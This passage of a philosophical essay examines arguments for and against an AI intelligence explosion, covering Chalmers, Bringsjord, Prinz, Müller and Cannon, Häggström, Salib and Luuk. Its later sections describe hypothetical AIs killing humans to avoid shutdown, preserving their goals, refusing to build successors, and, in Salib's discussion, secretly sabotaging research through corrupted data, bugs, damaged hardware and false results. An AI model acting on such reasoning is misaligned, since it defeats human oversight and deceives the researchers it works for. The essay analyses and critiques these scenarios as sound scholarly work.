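Ord also finds that whether a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, which would be a mathematical singularity, has the same answer on many different scales. For example, if a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, so does its logarithm. Two researchers using these two scales would agree about whether there was a singularity, though they might disagree about whether growth was faster than exponential. They might not agree about the singularity if one of the scales had a maximum, as a percentage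 does. So the choice of scale matters less for a literal singularity, which Chen and Ord both doubt will ever occur, than for the finite explosion that most defenders have in mind.

### Three ways round the problem

Chalmers shows how to state the argument without mentioning intelligence. Take some capacity G, such as programming ability. For any system x, let G′(x) be the highest level of G that x could give to a system it creates. G amplifies itself if two conditions hold:

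- We can create systems with more G than we have ourselves.
- From then on, whenever one system has more G than another, its G′ is higher by at least the same factor. This is the proportionality thesis, applied to G instead of intelligence.

G therefore grows by at least a constant factor in each generation, unless a defeater intervenes. H is a second capacity, one that we care about for its own sake, such as the ability to do science. Chalmers requires only that, for any given level of H, a high enough level of G guarantees it. If a level of H required a thousandfold increase in G, and G grew by 10 percent each generation, reaching it would take 73 generations.

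This solves the problem of what intelligence is, since G and H can be any capacities that meet the conditions. It also solves the problem of scale for H, which needs only a ranking because its condition mentions only higher and lower levels. The problem of scale remains for G, because its conditions involve ratios, and "10 percent more programming ability" has no definite meaning without a unit. A defender who follows Chalmers should therefore choose a G that has a unit.

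When Jones's equation was extended to AI, A stood for computational efficiency, which has a natural unit, the amount of research done per chip. Ord observes that by using this measure in a 2026 model, Davidson and colleagues avoided having to decide how intelligent a system is.

But an efficiency explosion is not yet an intelligence explosion, and Ord says the lack of a model of an intelligence explosion remains an important gap. He adds that even unlimited computing power might not produce a system that excels at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off on other tasks.

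A defender might answer that a huge population of researchers is a kind of superior mind. Hutter allows that a growing society could undergo an intelligence explosion if we regard it as a single organism, much as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But he sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is. So the defender can measure efficiency, but needs further evidence to connect it to the machines that Good described.

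Hutter takes the opposite approach and defines intelligence itself. With the AI researcher Shane Legg, he defines it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

Here π is the agent, V is its expected score in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simpler environments count for more, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20. Υ always lies between 0 and 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, has the highest possible value.

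Hutter says that an intelligence explosion looks impossible at face value because the scale has a top. He adds that a tiny advantage near the top might decide which agents survive or hold power, so a small numerical gain could still have enormous effects. The formula therefore doesn't settle whether intelligence can explode, but it shows that "more intelligent" can have an exact meaning for any two agents, human or artificial. It is much less useful for testing S1. Eden objects that K is hard, if not impossible, to determine, and that the measure still lacked empirical validation in 2016.

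Practical tests have the reverse problem. METR can measure the length of the tasks an AI system completes, but Ord points out that even an infinite result would mean only that the system was perfectly reliable at that kind of task. It might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

### Predictions that could fail

A defender can also answer the charge of vagueness by making a specific prediction. No one seems to have made this reply to Chen, but any singularitarian willing to name a threshold could. A sustained twofold acceleration of AI research, which Anthropic has looked for and not found, is a natural choice.

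Suppose the efficiency of AI software has been tripling every year while staff and computing power grew steadily. If AI doubled the pace and the other inputs grew as before, efficiency would rise ninefold a year. A defender could predict that ninefold growth will begin within two years of AI systems taking over nine-tenths of research work, measured by the staff time it used to take, and that it will last at least a year. If AI takes over that much work and efficiency still only triples each year, the prediction is false, even if the defender replies, perhaps correctly, that progress would have slowed down without AI.

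Success would show that AI had sped up research, but not that the pace would keep rising. Stronger claims need separate tests.

| Prediction | What would count against it | What success would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the pace of AI research for at least a year | AI does most of the work, but the pace hardly changes | Whether the pace keeps rising |
| With staff and chips held constant, each doubling of efficiency is quicker than the last | Several doublings in a row take as long as before, or longer | Whether the machines also become more intelligent |
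| By a stated date, one AI system outperforms the best human experts at every task on a published list | The date passes and experts still win at some of the tasks | Whether it can also do work that is not on the list |

The last prediction could serve as a forecasting question. The people who set it would have to publish resolution criteria in advance, saying who judges the result, what evidence counts, and what happens if a task on the list turns out to be faulty. They would also have to deal with the word "likely" in S1, because someone who gives an event an 80 percent chance isn't refuted if it fails to happen. Forecasters handle this by scoring their predictions. A common method squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 80 percent gets a penalty of 0.64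 and one of 30 percent gets 0.09. A long series of large penalties is good evidence that the forecaster's methods are poor, though a single one proves little.

A threshold and a date make S1 testable, but they don't make it plausible, because implausible claims can also pass Popper's test. The post *What does Popper’s falsifiability criterion achieve?* (2012) quotes a reader, Michael Kennedy, who remarks that a prophecy that the world will end tomorrow passes it. So does "I will win a gold medal at Rio".

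People can also make testable forecasts but treat the evidence unscientifically. Popper accused Marxists of reinterpreting their theory whenever its predictions failed. A singularitarian who replaces each missed date with a later one, without asking what went wrong, deserves the same criticism. This is the fairest form of the charge of pseudoscience, but it applies to individuals, not to the concept, and not every forecaster is guilty of it. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky, for example, gave up both his prediction of a singularity by 2021 and the argument from hardware trends behind it.

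### Whether to drop the concept

Chen's eliminativism doesn't follow from the trilemma. Only the charge that the concept is meaningless would require discarding it, and the other two horns give no reason to do so. Physicists who doubt that density ever becomes infinite still speak of the singularity in a black hole, because the term marks where their theory stops working. Scientists whose data fit two hypotheses still need a way to describe both.

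Chen also urges researchers to give up escapist fantasies about the singularity and work on real-world problems. This assumes that an intelligence explosion is not a real-world problem. He would need evidence against S1 to show that, but if S1 is meaningless, there can be no evidence against it.

He could argue more modestly that the word causes more trouble than it is worth, whichever horn is correct. The best evidence for this is how easily people confuse its meanings. Eden finds that "singularity" refers to two very different futures, one in which machines surpass us and may threaten our existence, and another in which people merge with technology and overcome disease and ageing. Eden says that the popular media mix the two up, and that even a magazine article written to debunk myths about AI did so. A reader could easily mistake evidence that AI research is speeding up for evidence that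 people will soon live forever.

People also attach religious hopes to the word. A character in Ken MacLeod's 1999 novel *The Cassini Division* calls the singularity the "rapture of the nerds", after some Christians' belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven. Eden reports that many critics see the singularity as a religious idea, and one essay in his collection is titled "Belief in The Singularity Is Fideistic", meaning that it rests on faith. The resemblance is real, since some singularitarians expect an approaching date, transformed bodies and victory over death. Hutter wrote in 2012 that organizations devoted to extending human life, ideally without limit, were "sprouting like mushrooms" alongside the singularity movement.

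This is a good reason to distrust some forecasts, because people who hope the singularity will save them from dying have a motive to believe it will come within their lifetimes. But that motive has no bearing on whether machines can improve themselves, just as a patient's hope for a cure has none on whether the drug works. Although some religious prophets also predict doom, the comparison with religion fits people who look forward to a singularity better than researchers who want to prevent one.

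Singularitarians have their own reason to drop the word "singularity", which is that it lets critics dismiss them without answering their arguments. Eden complains that talk of the rapture and of killer robots from films has made concern about AI seem illegitimate.

Walsh suggests a better remedy than eliminating the concept, which is to keep the question and drop its associations. He regrets that people associate the singularity with life extension and transhumanism, the movement to use technology to go beyond human limits, because this has distracted them from a "fundamental and important issue". The issue is whether machines will be able to improve their own intelligence exponentially and quickly leave us behind. Walsh himself thinks they probably won't.

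His position also shows how much of S2 can hold without S1. In 2016 he predicted superhuman machine intelligence within 30 or 40 years and called for immediate planning, particularly for AI's effects on work and war. He thought people might have to program much of that intelligence themselves, slowly and painfully, and that the effects might then be less dramatic than optimists or pessimists expect.

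Replacing "singularity" with "intelligence explosion" would remove most of the religious associations but leave some of the ambiguity, since Hutter uses "intelligence explosion" for a finite rise and Cunningham and colleagues use it for an infinite one.

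## Other arguments that offer the defender only bad options

Chen's trilemma is mostly about a word and a trend, so a defender could answer every part of it without showing that a machine can build a better machine. Four other arguments are about the machines themselves. Selmer Bringsjord argues that they can't build anything of a higher kind, and Jesse Prinz argues that if they could, we would already be doomed. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a truly intelligent machine could question its goals, and Peter Salib argues that an AI would not want a successor. Müller and Cannon's argument is a trilemma, and the other three are dilemmas.

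### A higher class of machine

Computer scientists classify machines by the problems they could solve with unlimited time and memory. A Turing machine, the idealized computer that Turing described in 1936, can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can. But Turing proved that it can't solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. A machine that could solve this problem would belong to a higher class.

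Bringsjord, a philosopher, built an argument on these classes in a 2012 essay, "Belief in the Singularity Is Logically Brittle". As Chalmers presents it in his reply, the main claim is that a machine at the Turing level can never create one above it. For pure calculation, this is correct. Suppose a program could write a second program that solved the halting problem. Running one after the other would amount to a single program that solves it, and Turing showed that no such program exists. Bringsjord adds that human minds are above the Turing level. Together, the two claims leave a defender with these options:

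- If human minds are at the Turing level, the machines we build can never rise above it. They therefore never become AI++, and Chalmers's third premise is false.
- If human minds are above the Turing level, machines at that level never match us, and his first premise is false.

The first option assumes that AI++ must belong to a higher class. Chalmers replies that if people are at the Turing level, then so are mice and apes, which means one class covers the whole range from mice to Einstein. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of that class.

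The classes also don't depend on speed. A program that takes a billion years to choose a chess move is in the same class as one that takes a second. Replying to a different critic, Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. It would work about 160 million times as fast as the whole project without belonging to a higher class, and Chalmers thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. Recent progress hasn't involved a change of class either, since the AI systems behind METR's rising task lengths all ran on ordinary computers. So an intelligence explosion doesn't need a higher class, and a defender can accept that no machine will ever solve the halting problem.

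Chalmers's second reply to this option is that the proof covers only what a machine can create by calculating. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can simulate, an AI that could observe and manipulate them might direct the construction of a machine that uses them. Similarly, builders can assemble a crane that lifts far more than they can.

As for the second option, Chalmers sees little reason to believe that human minds are above the Turing level. Bringsjord has defended the idea elsewhere by appealing to Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The argument is that people can see that these statements are true, so human minds must do something that rule-following machines can't. Chalmers thinks such arguments fail. A common objection is that to see this, people would first have to know that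 the system is consistent, and often they don't.

Chalmers adds that even if Bringsjord is right about human minds, brains are natural objects, so engineers could in principle exploit whatever process gives brains their extra power. This reply is weaker than the others because Chalmers's first premise sets a time limit of a few centuries. Engineers might need much longer if brains rely on a physical process that nobody has yet discovered.

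Wiedermann (2012) takes a similar approach in *A computability argument against superintelligence*. He describes an infinite hierarchy of cognitive systems, some of them more powerful than any Turing machine, and calls every level above the human one superintelligence. Chalmers's first reply works here too. If the levels measure computational power, a machine could outperform every living scientist without reaching the level above the human one.

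Bringsjord also makes a complaint that doesn't depend on computational classes. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) argues that neither reasoning nor observation supports belief in the Singularity. This is closer to Chen's complaint about the evidence than to a proof that machines can't improve themselves, and measurements of AI research could answer it.

### Arguments that prove too much

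In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, Prinz (2012), also a philosopher, says that Chalmers's argument proves "both too much and too little". According to Prinz, if the reasoning were right, the singularity would already exist and we would be doomed. So a defender must either give up the reasoning or accept that we are doomed.

Prinz relies on Bostrom's simulation argument. If civilizations like ours usually produce superintelligent machines, and those machines run many detailed simulations of such civilizations, then most people with experiences like ours live in simulations. With 999 simulated civilizations for every real one, the chance that ours is real would be one in 1,000. A singularity would then almost certainly have happened already, in the world outside the simulation. Prinz adds that the simulators would probably destroy us before we could build an AI++ that threatened them.

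This conclusion doesn't contradict any of Chalmers's premises, because destruction by the simulators would be a defeater. But if a defeater is almost certain, his conclusion is true but gives us very little information about our future. To that extent, the charge that his argument proves too little is fair. Prinz also mentions more ordinary ways we might destroy ourselves, such as disease, weapons and environmental damage. Chalmers answers that he is happy with the limited conclusion.

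Chalmers has some sympathy with the simulation argument, so he instead questions the prediction of doom. He expects superintelligent beings to run millions of simulations at once, leave them unwatched, and look only at the statistics afterwards. An unwatched simulation poses little danger to its makers, because the main risk is that something inside it influences an observer. Suppose there are 1,000 unwatched simulations for every watched one. Even if the makers destroyed every civilization they watched, the chance that ours was among them would be about 0.1 percent.

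Both sides are guessing how beings far more intelligent than us would do science. Chalmers's guess is also less comforting than he suggests, because simulators who leave a simulation running overnight may well switch it off in the morning.

But a defender can keep all three of Chalmers's premises without winning this exchange, because those premises aren't about simulations. To get from them to doom, Prinz must also assume that superintelligent machines would simulate vast numbers of people, that simulated people would have experiences like ours, and that the simulators would feel threatened. The defender can reject any of these assumptions.

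A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley suggested a better argument of this type. In it, a superteacher is someone we have taught to teach better than every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. The wording closely follows Good's, yet hardly anyone expects schools to improve explosively.

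Chalmers thinks the comparison deserves reflection. He says it is unclear whether we could produce a superteacher. It is also doubtful that a teacher who is 10 percent better produces pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and the limits of the human brain may shrink the gains. Machines may be different, since engineers can give a program, unlike a pupil, more memory and faster chips. The parody therefore doesn't refute Good, but it shows that his "unquestionably" was too quick, because his conclusion also needs something like the proportionality thesis.

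### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon don't deny that machines could become superintelligent. Their target is the argument that such machines might wipe us out. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, give it two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

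The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom formulated in 2012. It allows for a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and that would turn people into paperclips if it could.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. General intelligence, which people have, includes the ability to step back and ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. In one of their examples, a chess program just looks for the best move, while an adult playing a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win.

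| Meaning of "intelligence" | Problem, according to Müller and Cannon |
|---|---|
| General in premise 1, instrumental in premise 2 | Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow |
| General in both | Premise 2 is doubtful, because the machine could question its goals and change them |
| Instrumental in both | Premise 1 is doubtful, because a machine that never looks beyond its task would not escape human control |

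This argument has the form of a trilemma, but Müller and Cannon call it a dilemma because they treat the first row as the problem and the other two as failed attempts to fix it.

Müller and Cannon develop the last row with an imaginary, massively improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who worry about such a machine assume it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They also assume it could not work out that some goals are better than others, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary, and ask why a program that can look far enough beyond the board to notice the off switch would not also notice that its goal is open to question.

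The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He chooses the last row and argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any part of intelligence, including thinking about goals, that doesn't serve some goal.

Suppose the paperclip machine considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. But Häggström imagines a case in which it would switch. A more powerful AI threatens to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if the machine agrees. The machine would accept,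 because doing so leads to the most paperclips. It can therefore reflect on its final goal, and even change it, using only instrumental reasoning.

Häggström answers the charge of arbitrariness by distinguishing two things Müller and Cannon could mean when they call a thought "accessible" to a machine: that the machine can consider the thought, or that it can conclude the thought is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider the claim that killing everyone has negative utility. But if "utility" means the number of games it wins, the claim is false, and greater intelligence makes a machine less likely to accept false claims. The machine could also understand that killing people breaks the Ten Commandments without changing its behavior, because its goal is to win at Go.

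Häggström says this reply would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and any agent who knew them would act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He admits that part of his defence is circular here, because it assumes that a superintelligent machine can have a fixed final goal, which the Tall Order would rule out. He doubts that the Tall Order is true, but thinks we should give it some probability. Someone who gives it 30 percent, and would otherwise put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent, should still put the risk at 7 percent, or higher because objective morality might not favour us. Bostrom has pointed out that if morality required only that pleasure be as great as possible, a moral machine might turn all available matter, including our brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure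 per kilogram.

Häggström's reply is convincing for a machine with one clear final goal, but it is harder to predict what a machine with a jumble of conflicting goals would do. He thinks people change their goals partly because they don't know what their final goals are, or whether they have any. An AI system that learned its goals in training might be in the same position, and Müller and Cannon could argue that it would revise its goals as people do.

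Even so, the argument for existential risk requires only that some harmful goals be compatible with superintelligence, not that every goal be. Müller and Cannon point out that people sometimes reflect on their goals and improve them, but "sometimes" isn't enough to make a superintelligent machine safe. According to *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, some people become kinder as they learn more, but others don't. Müller and Cannon themselves allow that there may be a continuum between their two kinds of intelligence, and a machine somewhere in the middle could notice the off switch without ever asking whether winning at Go matters.

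### Would an AI want a successor?

The same website gives the usual view of self-improvement: "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will." Being more capable should help an AI achieve whatever goal it has. Häggström lists self-improvement and preserving one's final goal among the aims that almost any sufficiently intelligent AI would adopt. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) in effect argues that these two aims conflict. He says that a more capable AI threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons that it threatens us. He writes of AIs fearing and wanting things, but adds that readers can take these words as metaphors. His argument requires only that AIs act as if they had fears and wants.

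Suppose an AI that makes paperclips considers building a more capable successor. It needs to align the successor, which means making sure that the successor's goals match its own. Salib goes through the ways it might try:

- It could copy its own programmed goal. But if that goal gives each AI credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two become rivals for the same metal.
- It could make both AIs answer to a single shared goal. But AIs don't always learn the goal that their training rewards. The first AI may have come to value bending metal, while the second finds that casting is faster and comes to value that. To an AI that values bending, this would be a disaster.
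- It could run many exact copies of itself. But if it values the metal that it bends itself, each copy is a competitor, and large groups often behave in ways that none of their members want.
- It could move to faster hardware. Salib considers this fairly low-risk, but the AI might have to build a chip factory, and people might notice.

An experiment with a simpler system shows how an AI can learn the wrong goal. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up one key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key increased the AI's reward. The researchers then tested it with twice as many keys as chests, and it kept collecting keys it could never use.

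The last item on Salib's list is a significant gap in his argument, which gives an AI little reason to avoid faster hardware. Faster hardware is all that Solomonoff's speed explosion needs. The need for better chips would also be less of an obstacle if people were already building them.

Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to see that this is dangerous, and to align its successor. For each order, the table gives Salib's ratings of how dangerous it seems for people at first sight and how dangerous the world would be if that order were likely.

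| Order | What the AI does | Danger at first sight | Danger if the order is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Improve, see, align | Starts, then stops when it sees the danger | Moderate | Moderate or high |
| 2. Improve, align, see | Starts and never stops | High | Low |
| 3. See, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low | Low |
| 4. See, align, improve | Starts as soon as it can | Low | Low |
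| 5. Align, see, improve | Starts as soon as it can | High | Low |
| 6. Align, improve, see | Starts as soon as it can | High | Low |

An AI holds back from improving itself only while it is able to do so, sees the danger and can't yet remove it. That happens only if alignment comes last, as in orders 1 and 3. Salib's low first rating for order 4 therefore looks like a mistake. He says the AI would have to solve both alignment and self-improvement before it could start, but so would the AI in orders 5 and 6, which he rates as highly dangerous. He later groups orders 4, 5 and 6 together.

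Salib thinks that order 3 is by far the most likely, because abilities should arrive in order of difficulty. An AI that deliberately improves itself must already understand that it has goals and that a better system might pursue different ones, which is enough to see the danger. It also needs advanced research skills. Alignment should be harder still, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than a capable and aligned one. The evidence in 2023 fitted this order. Most people and GPT-4 could follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few people could improve the best AI systems, and nobody had solved alignment.

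He argues that even if he is wrong about the order, the outcome is usually good. In orders 4 to 6, alignment is easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so they should soon be able to align it with human interests. In orders 2, 5 and 6, alignment is easier than seeing the danger, so it must happen almost by itself. Someone who fears self-improving machines therefore faces a dilemma. If alignment is hard, the machines won't improve themselves, and if it is easy, we can make them safe.

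The second half of this dilemma is weaker. Alignment could be easier for an AI than for us, because an AI might test thousands of slightly altered copies of itself and check what each tries to do. Salib argues that AIs would have no great advantage, since nobody can yet read the goals a system has learned. But an AI that solved alignment first would use the solution to preserve its own goals rather than ours.

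The first half assumes that an AI has either solved alignment or not. An AI might instead weigh the odds. Suppose it could achieve 10 units of whatever it values by staying as it is, while a successor would achieve 100 if it had the same goals and none if it had different ones. Building the successor is worthwhile if the chance of matching goals is above 10 percent. The bigger the expected improvement, the more risk it makes sense to take.

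Salib could answer that the risk grows with every generation. If each successor has a 99 percent chance of keeping its maker's goals, the original goals have only a 61 percent chance of surviving the 49 generations in the earlier example of 10 percent gains. The first AI can't rely on its successors to stop in time, because a successor whose goals had changed would have no reason to protect the old ones. So an AI might accept one large improvement but refuse to begin a long series of small ones, which is the more likely form of an intelligence explosion.

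### When people direct the improvement

Salib's argument is consistent with all of Chalmers's premises. An AI that could build a better one but declined would be a motivational defeater, like the selfish machine that Good imagined in 1962. Salib adds a detailed reason to expect this defeater and predicts when it would appear. He expects progress to level off for a time once AIs reach roughly the level of an average human, "at least if AIs have their way".

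At present, people decide whether to train the next model and assign the research that goes into it. Even when Claude leads part of Anthropic's research, people supervise it. An AI in this position can help build a successor without wanting one, or even knowing that it is helping. To stop the process, it would have to refuse the work or secretly do it badly.

Salib concedes most of this. He says people could push AI past the human level themselves, or run millions of human-level AIs that together amount to a superintelligence. In a footnote he adds that people might improve AI by using narrow AI systems that have no awareness of their own goals. He calls this "a serious danger" but doesn't count it as self-improvement, because the systems wouldn't be acting on goals of their own. But the feedback loop an explosion needs would still be running.

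Refusal also has to be nearly universal to prevent an intelligence explosion. Suppose ten laboratories each have an AI capable of designing its successor, and each AI independently has a 90 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one cooperates is still 65 percent. And a laboratory could retrain an AI that openly refused.

Salib answers that AIs might coordinate better than people do. They might show one another their code to prove what they intend, exact copies could predict one another's decisions, and there might be very few of them at first. He suggests they could stop people from building something more capable by corrupting research data, putting bugs in code, damaging hardware and producing false results that lead researchers into dead ends. This might well prevent superintelligence. But AIs that could do all this undetected would already be out of human control, so this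 is not a good reason to feel safer.

Salib's prediction has not been tested since he wrote the first version in May 2023. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has kept rising, but the AIs haven't been free to decide, and it is debatable whether any of them is "human-level", by which he roughly means reaching the average human level at every mental task.

People could still decide to stop, which would be a motivational defeater in Chalmers's sense. If Salib is right, they might have some time to solve alignment first, but his argument doesn't make them more likely to use that time.

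### What these arguments deny, and what Chen's denies

None of the four arguments includes the claim that each machine would be only slightly better than the last. Two other works come closer to that objection. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) uses a mathematical model of a reasoning agent to argue that an AI faces important limits on how far it can improve its predictions by modifying itself. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) presents a "fast-takeoff dilemma", which concerns speed.

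In Luuk's model, a researcher tests one idea after another. With probability β the researcher picks a good idea, and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a fraction r of the ideas are good. The chance that a test succeeds is therefore β + (1 − β)r. Suppose β is 0.9 for a superintelligent researcher and 0.1 for an ordinary one. If half the ideas are good, they succeed 95 and 55 percent of the time, so superintelligence makes research only about 1.7 times as fast. If one idea in 100 is good, they succeed about 90 and 11 percent of the time, and superintelligence makes research about eight times as fast. But each success requires at least one test, so if a test takes a month, even a perfect researcher makes at most 12 discoveries a year. Superintelligence therefore either speeds up research only a little, or speeds it up a lot but may still leave it slow.

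The model leaves out thinking of ideas that aren't in the pool and inventing quicker tests, which are two of the most useful things a more intelligent researcher could do. Luuk also accepts that the bottleneck is much weaker for purely digital work, so his dilemma counts more against rapid progress in medicine or chip-making than against a software intelligence explosion, where many experiments take only hours.

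The next table shows what would happen to S1 and S2 if each of the main arguments succeeded.

| Argument | S1: a singularity is likely soon | S2: we should act to make it go well |
|---|---|---|
| Chen | Unsupported, meaningless or about a mathematical artefact, depending on the horn | Meaningless on the third horn only |
| Bringsjord | False, if it means AI++ | Little left to prepare for |
| Prinz | False for us, because a catastrophe comes first | Probably futile |
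| Müller and Cannon | Unaffected | Less urgent, because the machines might correct their own goals |
| Salib | Less likely, unless people direct the improvement | More worthwhile, because we would have time to act |

Chen's argument depends on the phrase "technological singularity", whereas Bringsjord's and Salib's would be unchanged if everyone said "machines that build much better machines" instead. Bringsjord and Salib make claims about what machines can or would do, so a defender can't answer them by choosing better words. But they also have more to prove than Chen does, because they need to be right about computation or about the behaviour of machines that don't yet exist.

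A critic can't simply add the arguments together, because some of them conflict. Bringsjord denies that machines can reach AI++, while Prinz's doom requires that they already have. Salib relies on the orthogonality thesis, because an AI has reason to fear a successor only if their goals might differ. But a strong version of Müller and Cannon's view would imply that reflection leads every sufficiently intelligent machine to the same goals, and an AI that recognized this would have much less reason to hold back from creating one.

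These last two arguments could form a dilemma, though neither paper presents it. Either intelligence can go with any goals, in which case AIs will be reluctant to build successors, or it leads to good goals, in which case the successors will be safe. This is a better argument against disaster than either half alone. The most promising reply is to deny the first half, because an AI's reluctance may not stop the next machine from being built if people direct the improvement.

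In his 2012 reply to his commentators, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the prospects for a full-blown singularity might depend largely on it. Bringsjord and Prinz were among those commentators, and the later papers by Müller and Cannon and by Salib don't examine the thesis either. Salib even says self-improvement might not be technically difficult. Thorstad's objections and the attempts to measure the returns to AI research test much more directly whether each machine could build a sufficiently better one.
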